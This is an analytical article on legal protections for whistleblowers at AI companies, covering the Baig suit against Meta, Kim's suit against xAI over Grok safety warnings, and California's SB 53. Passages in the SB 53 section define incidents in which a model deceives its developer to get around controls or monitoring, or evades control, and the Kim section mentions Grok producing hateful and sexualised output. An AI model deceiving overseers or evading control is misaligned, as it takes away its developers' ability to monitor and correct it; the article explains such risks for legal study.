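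He says his bosses threatened him for years over his reports. In January 2024 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the company's general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix the risk of data theft. In November he filed a form with the SEC, accusing Meta of failing to tell investors about serious cybersecurity risks. In December he told Zuckerberg about the filing in a second letter. About a month later he told Meta that he had also complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that handles such complaints. Meta dismissed him the month after that.

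Baig sued in federal court in California on 8 September 2025. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) lists the defendants as Meta, Zuckerberg, WhatsApp's head Will Cathcart and three current or former engineering leaders.

Meta said it dismissed Baig for poor performance. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the suit "a familiar playbook" in which a dismissed employee goes public with distorted claims. The company told SecurityWeek that Baig was a software engineering manager, not a security chief, and another spokesperson said several directors ranked above him. Baig's lawyer responded by sending Bloomberg Law a press release and e-mails in which Meta employees called Baig head of security. The law protects employees of any rank, so his title matters mainly for his credibility and for how much he could have known.

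The same spokesperson said that the Labor Department had dismissed Baig's complaint. According to the lawsuit, the department had made no final decision after more than 180 days. Both statements can be true, because an OSHA finding is not final if the employee objects in time and asks for a hearing.

### Protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Its whistleblower section covers companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, which in practice mostly means listed companies. It also covers subsidiaries whose figures appear in the parent's consolidated accounts, so Baig could sue even though WhatsApp is not itself listed.

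To be protected, the employee must report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The list does not include danger to users or breach of an order from another regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law.

The employee must also reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories, but does not have to name the statute. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers California revived the claim of two company lawyers who had suspected shareholder fraud and asked for an investigation.

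The Act protects employees who report to a supervisor, to a colleague with the power to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress, but not those who go to a newspaper. The same appeals court ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that the Act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing dismissed after they spoke to a Seattle reporter about the company's internal controls.

Anyone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to OSHA. If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to a federal court, as Baig did, and the court considers it afresh. An employer cannot use an arbitration clause in the employment contract to keep such a case out of court.

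The employee must then show that the employer knew or suspected that he had made a protected report, and that the report contributed to the dismissal. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that he need not prove the employer meant to retaliate. Once he shows both, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, as it does in California.

The timing of Baig's dismissal helps him on this point, since Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing. Meta's best answer would be poor reviews from before his first protected report. Poor reviews from 2022 or 2023 would support Meta if his early warnings were only about access to data and the January 2024 letter was the first to allege a breach of SEC rules. If the early warnings also concerned investors, the same reviews might be evidence of retaliation.

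An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. The Act also allows special damages, which courts have interpreted to include damages for emotional distress. Baig is asking for his job back, lost pay and damages for emotional distress but, as far as press accounts show, not interest or legal costs.

### The rulings of 2026

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler first dismissed the case on 23 March 2026, four days after the hearing, but allowed Baig to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) says she found that he had not adequately alleged reporting a breach of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not set out facts that matched the elements of securities or wire fraud.

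Baig also relied on the rule that listed companies must maintain internal accounting controls, which ensure, for example, that staff spend money only with authorisation and record it correctly. According to Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026), the judge found that his cybersecurity reports did not relate to such controls. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the dismissed suit as one about possible violations of an FTC order, which are not among the frauds the Act lists.

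By September he had improved his complaint enough for part of the case to proceed. Berg (2026) reported in *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit* that the judge ruled he had plausibly alleged that his reports that Meta violated SEC rules were protected activity.

In October, Meta asked the court to end the case permanently. Eslinger's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* (2026) reports the company's argument that the fourth version of the complaint still did not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of Baig's protected activity. This is a serious defence in a large company, because although Baig wrote to the chief executive, a manager several levels down may have rated his work without ever hearing of the letter.

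Salesforce, a software company, had recently won the dismissal of a similar suit by a former employee named Wirth (*Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*, 2026). Marsha Kazarosian, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told the publication that the main question was whether Salesforce knew or suspected that Wirth was engaging in protected activity when it fired him. She thought the court might have dismissed a claim that deserved a trial.

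On 27 November the court ruled that Meta and three executives must face Baig's claim, because he had plausibly alleged that they knew about or suspected his protected reports. According to *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026), those reports accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy program.

At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would be a violation. No court has found that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access, that Meta misled anyone or that it dismissed Baig for his reports. Unless they settle, both sides would normally now exchange documents and question witnesses. Baig, who had lawyers, needed four versions of his complaint to reach this stage, after more than three years of reports and two letters to the chief executive.

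### When poor security deceives shareholders

A company may defraud its shareholders by describing its security falsely, though not merely by having poor security. The SEC made this argument against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. SolarWinds had posted a statement on its website claiming, among other things, that it carefully controlled access to its systems. The SEC alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed. In 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the SEC to pursue its claim that the statement misled investors. He rejected its separate claim about accounting controls, much as Beeler later rejected Baig's. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

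A warning about future risks can also mislead. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had told investors that user data might be misused and that this could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that investors could sue over this warning.

The same suit later showed how much depends on the exact statement. The plaintiffs bought shares between February 2017 and July 2018, according to the court's order in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors’ Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026) reports that one remaining question was what executives intended by some of their statements. In February 2026 the judge let the investors proceed over the original misuse of data in 2015 but not over its continued misuse. They also could not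 rely on what Facebook had said about its internal investigation, as MLex's *Meta must face narrowed claims in US securities litigation, judge rules* (2026) explains. An employee does not have to meet the same standard as investors who sue for fraud, but the suit suggests that a careful report should identify the statement, the fact that contradicts it and the people who knew.

Baig's other argument linking security to shareholders' interests relies on an FTC order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy and to accept the order, which has been in force since 2020 and also covers WhatsApp. Breaking it could bring another large penalty, and investors might want to know about that risk. The order also requires Zuckerberg to certify compliance, and a false certification can bring criminal penalties.

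This argument has more steps than the first, and each can fail. Meta must have broken the order and misled investors about it, and the risk must have been large enough to matter to them. Facebook's share price rose on the day in July 2019 when the press reported the $5 billion settlement, probably because investors had expected it. A bigger penalty might worry them more. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements to the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. However, misleading the public does not necessarily mean misleading shareholders.

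Another difficulty is that courts often treat a sentence such as "we take security seriously" as too general to mislead an investor. Employees of a company that says little about its security therefore have less to report under the Act than employees of one that makes detailed claims. Baig's allegation about falsified security reports has a similar weakness, because deceiving managers defrauds shareholders only if the company repeats the falsehood to investors or hides the truth from them.

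### The Dodd-Frank Act and SEC awards

The Dodd-Frank Act provides a second claim for people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. It also offers a reward, which is separate from that claim. The two acts differ in several ways that affect AI staff.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies registered with or reporting to the SEC, and their consolidated subsidiaries | Private companies as well |
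| Report needed | To a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | To the SEC, in writing |
| First step | Complaint to OSHA within 180 days | Lawsuit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Lost pay | Once, with interest | Twice, with interest |
| Emotional distress | Courts have allowed damages | Not among the listed remedies |
| Arbitration clause | Cannot block the claim | Courts have enforced it |

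Baig filed his SEC form about three months before his dismissal, so he seems to have met Dodd-Frank's main condition, but press accounts of his suit describe only a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. He may have preferred Sarbanes-Oxley for its arbitration rule or its damages for distress, although Dodd-Frank's double back pay is a considerable sum to give up.

People can receive an SEC award, which is a share of the penalties in a successful case, without having lost a job, and they can apply anonymously through a lawyer. The SEC generally excludes people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, unless they reported internally and then waited at least 120 days. Baig filed his SEC form ten months after his first letter to Zuckerberg, which would be long enough if the SEC treated a security manager as a compliance employee.

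The award is large only if the SEC acts and wins a large penalty. An engineer who gives up $500,000 a year to report a fault receives no award if the SEC never pursues it.

### What a stock market listing changes

Employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta in the United States already have Sarbanes-Oxley protection, because their employers are publicly traded. Staff abroad, such as those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, may not, because American courts have refused to apply the Act's whistleblower section to people who work outside the country. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), for example, a Morgan Stanley lawyer in Hong Kong lost for that reason.

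OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley did not yet cover their employees directly. Other parts of the law apply once a company has filed a registration statement, the document that describes the company to future investors. The whistleblower section applies only once the company has registered its shares under the securities exchange law or has a duty to file regular reports. That duty begins when the SEC declares the registration statement effective, usually just before trading starts. Coverage of xAI's employees begins when its owner, SpaceX, meets either condition, provided that SpaceX's consolidated accounts include xAI's figures.

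Until then, an employee who suspects that the company is deceiving its private investors can gain Dodd-Frank's protection by reporting to the SEC. Some employees may also have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the law protects employees of private contractors to listed companies. The contractors in that case advised mutual funds. An OpenAI engineer who worked on a contract for Microsoft could try this argument, but lower courts have tended to limit the protection to frauds that involve the listed company.

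Going public also means a company makes more statements that employees can compare with what they see at work. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify. A folder of weights that 600 colleagues can read is a weakness rather than an incident, so it would matter mainly if the annual report claimed that the company restricted access.

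If the engineer who found that folder told her manager only that it was dangerous, her position would be close to Baig's in March 2026. The date of her dismissal would matter too. The Act would not cover her if the company dismissed her the week before it listed. If it dismissed her the week after, a court might have to decide whether a warning she gave before the listing still counts.

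## The xAI engineer's lawsuit over Grok

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says it dismissed him in September 2025 because he kept warning that its chatbot, Grok, could discriminate by race and help people make weapons. He sued under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of many kinds of illegality, whereas Baig relies on federal securities law and has to connect poor security to a fraud on investors. Kim's warnings were about safety, and few laws at the time specified how safe a model had to be, so he has to show that he reported a suspected violation of law and not only a danger.

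### Nine months of warnings

Kim filed his suit on 9 June 2026 in a state court in Santa Clara County. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. He built a platform that the company used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025.

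He says he raised his concerns with these people, all of them inside the company or advising it:

| Date | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser | Too few resources for safety, after the release of Grok's image generator |
| January 2025 | Hendrycks and Ba | The risk that Grok would give usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons |
| Around June 2025 | Ba | Early signs that Grok was biased |
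| July 2025 | Keiran Paster, who led a research team | The need for stronger biological-risk tests and for training Grok to refuse dangerous questions |
| August 2025 | The legal department, Ba, another co-founder and safety staff | A written report on discrimination in the model |
| 12 September 2025 | Musk | An update on the bias project |

Kim alleges that Ba answered such warnings by saying that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim doesn't blame Musk. He alleges that Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. This would not clear xAI, since a company is generally liable when a manager fires someone in retaliation.

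### The dismissal and the missing reply

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. Kim says that on that Monday evening, Ba took him to an interview room and told him the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing Kim. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again that night, and that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing.

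Hendrycks is likely to be Kim's most important witness, because he heard part of the meeting and spoke to Ba afterwards. He is not neutral, because he co-founded the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, announced Kim as its president the week before the suit. But if Kim's account is right, Hendrycks objected to the dismissal immediately, months before that appointment.

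Kim also seeks the equity he lost. He alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop it from vesting, but his complaint gives neither an amount nor a vesting date. xAI might also cite his farewell post on X as evidence that he left on good terms. The post, quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, opened with "September was my last month at xAI!" and praised the systems his team had built. This is weak evidence, because people who need another job in the same industry have good reason to be polite.

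Neither xAI nor its owner, SpaceX, had commented when the press reported the suit. No later public report appears to describe an answer in court or a request for arbitration, so the latest known step is the complaint itself. Ba's version of the meeting is missing. He had left xAI in February 2026 for a post at the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*

SpaceX bought xAI that same month, five months after the dismissal. Kim is also suing SpaceX because, he says, it took on xAI's liabilities. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. The timing gave him publicity and perhaps some bargaining power, but it is not evidence of why Ba dismissed him.

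### Reports that section 1102.5 protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which also covered Aschenbrenner, protects internal reports as well as reports to a government agency. Reports to Musk, Ba and the legal department all seem to qualify, but those to Hendrycks might not if he was only an outside adviser.

The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so xAI could not dismiss Kim's findings as ordinary work for the safety team. It also applies if his superiors already knew about the problems, because of the California Supreme Court's ruling in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a nightclub worker who had complained to the owner about wages he had not paid her.

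Kim faces the same difficulty Aschenbrenner would have faced, because the section covers a report only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a page by Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, a law firm that represents employees, says the section also covers threats to public health or safety, but the section does not contain those words. California's protection for frontier AI employees does cover certain dangers, but it took effect after Kim lost his job.

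### Whether a "virtually guaranteed" violation is enough

Kim addresses this difficulty by alleging that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". On this view, an engineer who reports a missing safeguard is also reporting the unlawful acts that will result.

The argument has some support in case law, because courts do not require the employee to prove a violation or even name the law. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor told his superiors that he thought they could not prove a murder case and should drop it. A state appeals court let him sue, although he had never said which law the county would break by continuing. But the county was already prosecuting the defendant, whereas Kim's prediction about weapons would come true only if a user asked Grok for help with an attack and Grok gave it.

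In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), another appeals court also held that section 1102.5 does not protect employees who complain that a policy is unwise without suspecting a violation. A court could treat Kim's first warning, that safety had too few resources, as that kind of complaint.

Legal protection for his other warnings depends on which laws he could reasonably have had in mind. For the warning about weapons, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites a federal criminal statute on distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. According to the complaint, Kim was concerned that xAI would give such information to users it "knew or had reason to know" were planning violence. The statute is narrower: it requires the distributor to know that the recipient intends to use the information for a violent crime, and a company with millions of users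 seldom knows what any one of them intends. An engineer might reasonably miss that distinction, but Kim would still have to persuade a court that he suspected a crime and did not just fear a disaster.

Kim's warnings about bias have better facts behind them, because his August 2025 report described how Grok already behaved and did not depend on a forecast. But the law he cites is weaker. It is a section of the Government Code under which "no individual or group should be discriminated against" in the development or use of AI systems. The word "should" suggests a statement of policy, and it is doubtful that a company can violate one.

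Consumer law might give Kim a stronger claim, because California forbids companies to advertise qualities that a product lacks. He says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. If it was, xAI was already violating the law. But his complaint does not quote any such advertisement or describe a conversation in which he told a superior that xAI was misleading its customers.

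He also cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. In November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models acted outside human control, four advocacy groups invoked the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the companies. If a court agreed that unsafe development is an unfair practice, employees could more easily report it as a violation. Kim could cite such a ruling to show that his reading of the law was plausible, but the question in his case is what he reasonably believed in 2025.

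The most specific illegal act that Kim alleges may not help his case. He alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented features of a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. Kim does not say that he reported this himself, and section 1102.5 does not mention foreign law.

Grok's later behaviour only partly supports Kim's case. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, while Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a perceived political bias. Such hateful output is mostly legal in the United States. After Kim's dismissal, people used Grok on a large scale to digitally undress others, which caused what Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) calls a global uproar. Kim alleges that some of the images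 showed minors. Such images are plainly illegal, and they make it more plausible that weak safeguards lead to unlawful acts. But Kim does not say he had warned xAI about sexual images.

The phrase "virtually guaranteed" is therefore probably not enough by itself. Kim's best chance is the August report, because it contained findings rather than predictions and went to lawyers who could judge what the law required. A judge might well let a jury decide whether his belief was reasonable.

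His argument would be harder to use for a security concern. Loose permissions may make the theft of model weights likely, but an employee who reports them is describing a possible crime by an unknown person. If a thief had already copied the weights, the employee could report an actual violation.

### Proving the reason for a dismissal

If any of Kim's reports meets the legal condition, the burden of proof in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code favours him. He only has to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. xAI must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

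Some courts used to require employees suing under section 1102.5 to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext. California's supreme court rejected this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). A salesman at a paint company said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this, and the company later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that he did not have to disprove the company's reason, because a report can contribute to a dismissal even when the employee's performance was also poor.

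The timing helps Kim. Ba dismissed him within weeks of receiving the written report and three days after Kim briefed Musk. Kim is also suing under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which contains the state's 90-day presumption of retaliation. He says he sent his findings to Ba directly, so he has a simpler task than Baig, who had to show that the responsible managers at Meta knew about his reports.

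xAI's defence would depend on what "not working out" meant. The company might have evidence that the project had missed its deadlines or duplicated other work, and that it had no other role for Kim. It would then have to explain why it could not return him to the research tools he had led successfully. If Ba ended the project because he disliked its findings, the stated reason and the protected report would be almost the same thing. Ba's changing explanations, if Hendrycks confirms them under oath, would also make it hard for xAI to produce clear and convincing evidence of any one reason.

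A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 would be harder to judge. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the risky launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

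Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a federal law, write that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation. The two-step rule makes this easier than it sounds, because she would only have to show that her objections contributed to the dismissal. But she would first need to have reported a suspected violation of law, and an objection to a product launch may not qualify. OpenAI could then rely on its investigation, and might win even if the accusation was mistaken, provided it sincerely believed the accusation and would have dismissed any executive for the same conduct. A court would want to know when the male employee complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar behaviour, none of which is public.

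### Dismissal against public policy

Kim has a separate claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, the exception to at-will employment that Aschenbrenner might have tried to use. The policy must be fundamental and must have been well established at the time of the dismissal. Kim relies on the Labor Code's protection for whistleblowers and on the same Government Code section on discrimination in AI. A statement of policy may be more useful here than under section 1102.5, because this claim requires a policy but not necessarily a prohibition. xAI could reply that a general principle does not specify what an employer must not do.

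His closest precedent is *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). An inspector at an aircraft parts maker lost his job after complaining to his managers that the company was shipping defective parts. The supreme court allowed his claim because federal safety regulations covered the parts, even though he had not cited any regulation when he complained. Kim can say that he too warned of a dangerous product, but in September 2025 chatbots had no safety rules comparable to the detailed ones for aircraft parts in Green's case.

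The proof rules for this claim are also less favourable to Kim. The two-step rule of section 1102.6 does not apply, so he would have to show that his reports were a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor.

In a further claim, over his equity, Kim argues that xAI broke the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. The supreme court has suggested that an employer may breach this duty if it dismisses someone to avoid paying what they have already earned. Unvested equity is not clearly earned, so Kim may have a better chance of recovering its value in damages for retaliation.

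### Arbitration

Kim has asked for a jury, but he may not get one if he agreed to arbitration when he joined xAI. His complaint does not mention such an agreement. At least one other dispute between xAI and a former employee has gone to arbitration. OpenAI (2025) wrote, in its answer to a lawsuit by xAI, that a former xAI finance employee had described alleged illegal activity at the company in an arbitration demand.

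Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, usually in closed hearings and with very little chance of appeal. Congress exempted Sarbanes-Oxley claims from it, but claims under section 1102.5 are not exempt. An arbitrator would have to apply the same two-step rule, so Kim could still win. Arbitration would hurt other engineers more, because the decision would not bind any court and they might never learn from it whether California law protects a warning like his.

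Eight former SpaceX engineers recently avoided arbitration under a 2022 federal law that Kim cannot use. The law lets people who allege sexual harassment stay in court even if they have signed an arbitration agreement. SpaceX dismissed the engineers in 2022 after they helped to write an open letter criticising Musk's sexually charged posts. Like Kim, they allege retaliation under section 1102.5 and wrongful termination, but their claims, listed in Lieff Cabraser's *SpaceX Complaint*, also include sexual harassment.

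A federal appeals court ruled for the engineers by two votes to one on 10 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, the majority held that the engineers only had to allege harassment and did not yet have to show that the allegation could survive a motion to dismiss. The dissenting judge warned that employees could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". Kim alleges no harassment, so if he signed a similar arbitration agreement, he would need another ground for challenging it, such as unfair terms. The engineers sued in June 2024, and the courts have so far decided only where they may bring their case.

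## California's protection for frontier AI employees

Two weeks after xAI dismissed Kim, California enacted a law that protects some warnings about dangers even if nobody has done anything illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage extreme risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed. Both bills contained whistleblower provisions, which in SB 53 form a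 short chapter of the Labor Code.

### Companies and employees covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one.

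A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Parent companies count as affiliates, so xAI can qualify on SpaceX's revenue. No frontier developer may retaliate against protected staff, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

The new protection applies only to a covered employee, defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code chapter lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

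1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a foundation model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a foundation model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A foundation model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

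This list determines whose job qualifies, not what they may report. An engineer who works to prevent the theft of weights is covered even if no theft has occurred. Security staff also benefit because the first item mentions property. The corresponding item in the act's rules on which incidents companies must report to the state mentions only death and bodily injury. A company might therefore not have to report a theft of weights that caused only financial loss, but the staff responsible for preventing it would still be covered.

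It is less clear whether a researcher who mainly trains models but sometimes runs a safety test is "responsible" for the risk. The company first decides who is covered, because it must inform covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice or by writing to them every year. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to identify these employees and notify them. If a company identifies only a few, other staff may never learn that the act could protect them, although a court would look at their actual responsibilities.

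### Reporting a catastrophic danger

The act protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model will materially contribute to great harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

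- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as a loss of property.

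The word "storage" makes the definition relevant to the security of weights, but stealing a model is not a catastrophic risk by itself, however valuable the model is. An employee who reports poorly protected weights has to connect them to something the model might do after it is stolen. She might argue that a thief could copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards and use the model to plan a biological attack. Test results showing that the model can give expert-level help would make this argument much stronger, and without them the company could dismiss it as speculation.

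### Reporting a breach of the act

A covered employee is also protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act's rules for companies. This is the easier route for most security concerns, because the employee does not have to predict a disaster.

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A large developer that does not follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore hold a company to a limit it has published on how many people may read its weights, though the state sets no such limit itself.

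The rule addresses a concern Bommasani and colleagues raised about companies ignoring their own safety policies. They also called the security of unreleased weights a clear priority for disclosure, because the weights are valuable and many applications depend on them.

The act sets no minimum level of security. An engineer can check a specific commitment, such as "only 40 named employees can read unreleased weights", but staff will struggle to show a breach of a vague one, such as "we restrict access as appropriate". Companies may also redact details from the published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but they must keep the redacted details for five years. An employee who has read the full version could notice a breach that no outsider would see.

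The framework's item on model weights does not cover source code or research notes, so it would not have applied to the 2023 theft of details from OpenAI's internal forum. But the framework must also address risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. If a company publishes a commitment to monitor its models during internal use but leaves the monitoring off, an employee may have a breach to report.

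The act also forbids frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Under this rule, an employee could report a false public assurance about security even if the developer's framework was vague.

### Recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

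A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a person with authority over them. They may also report to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline accepts these reports.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether the act's references to the attorney general mean California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The act indirectly answers the first question by requiring the attorney general to report to California's legislature. The second question is open, and it matters to anyone who wants to testify in the U.S. Senate, as William Saunders did.

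California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public, but the act does not list it among the authorities to which a covered employee may report. An employee who used its public reporting system might have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects employees who report violations to any government agency. The act also does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

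Developers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. OpenAI's old requirement that staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities would probably break this rule today. A promise not to criticise the company in the press would break it only if it also restricted reports to the authorities.

Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

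A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee whose fear is sincere but unreasonable could therefore be entitled to monthly updates on a report for which the company could lawfully dismiss them.

Employee reports made under the act are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Beginning in 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

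### Proof and remedies

The act uses the same two-step burden of proof as section 1102.5, but it has no 90-day presumption of its own.

An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. An engineer whose shares are about to vest might value such an order more than damages awarded years later, although the act does not mention equity.

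A successful employee can also recover legal fees. Luskin points out that the act does not specify back pay or damages and does not block arbitration agreements. The omission of back pay and damages matters less to an employee who reported a violation of law, because they can also sue under section 1102.5. An employee who reported only a catastrophic danger cannot, and so depends most on how courts interpret that omission.

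Employees can sue only over their own treatment. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties cannot sue over a company's other breaches. The engineer could ask a court for her job back, but only the attorney general could seek a penalty against the company for leaving the weights readable.

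### The readable weights under SB 53

Suppose the engineer who found the readable weights works in California for a large frontier developer. Its framework allows only 40 named employees to access unreleased weights, and her job includes checking who has access. She finds that 600 people can open the file. She tells her manager, then the attorney general, and seven weeks later the company dismisses her.

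She is a covered employee because she helps manage the risk of theft. Both recipients qualify, and the difference between 40 and 600 gives her reasonable cause to believe the company has broken its framework. She would still be protected if she made a reasonable mistake about the permissions. In the original version of her case, no law prohibited what she reported, but here the company itself created the legal duty by publishing a limit.

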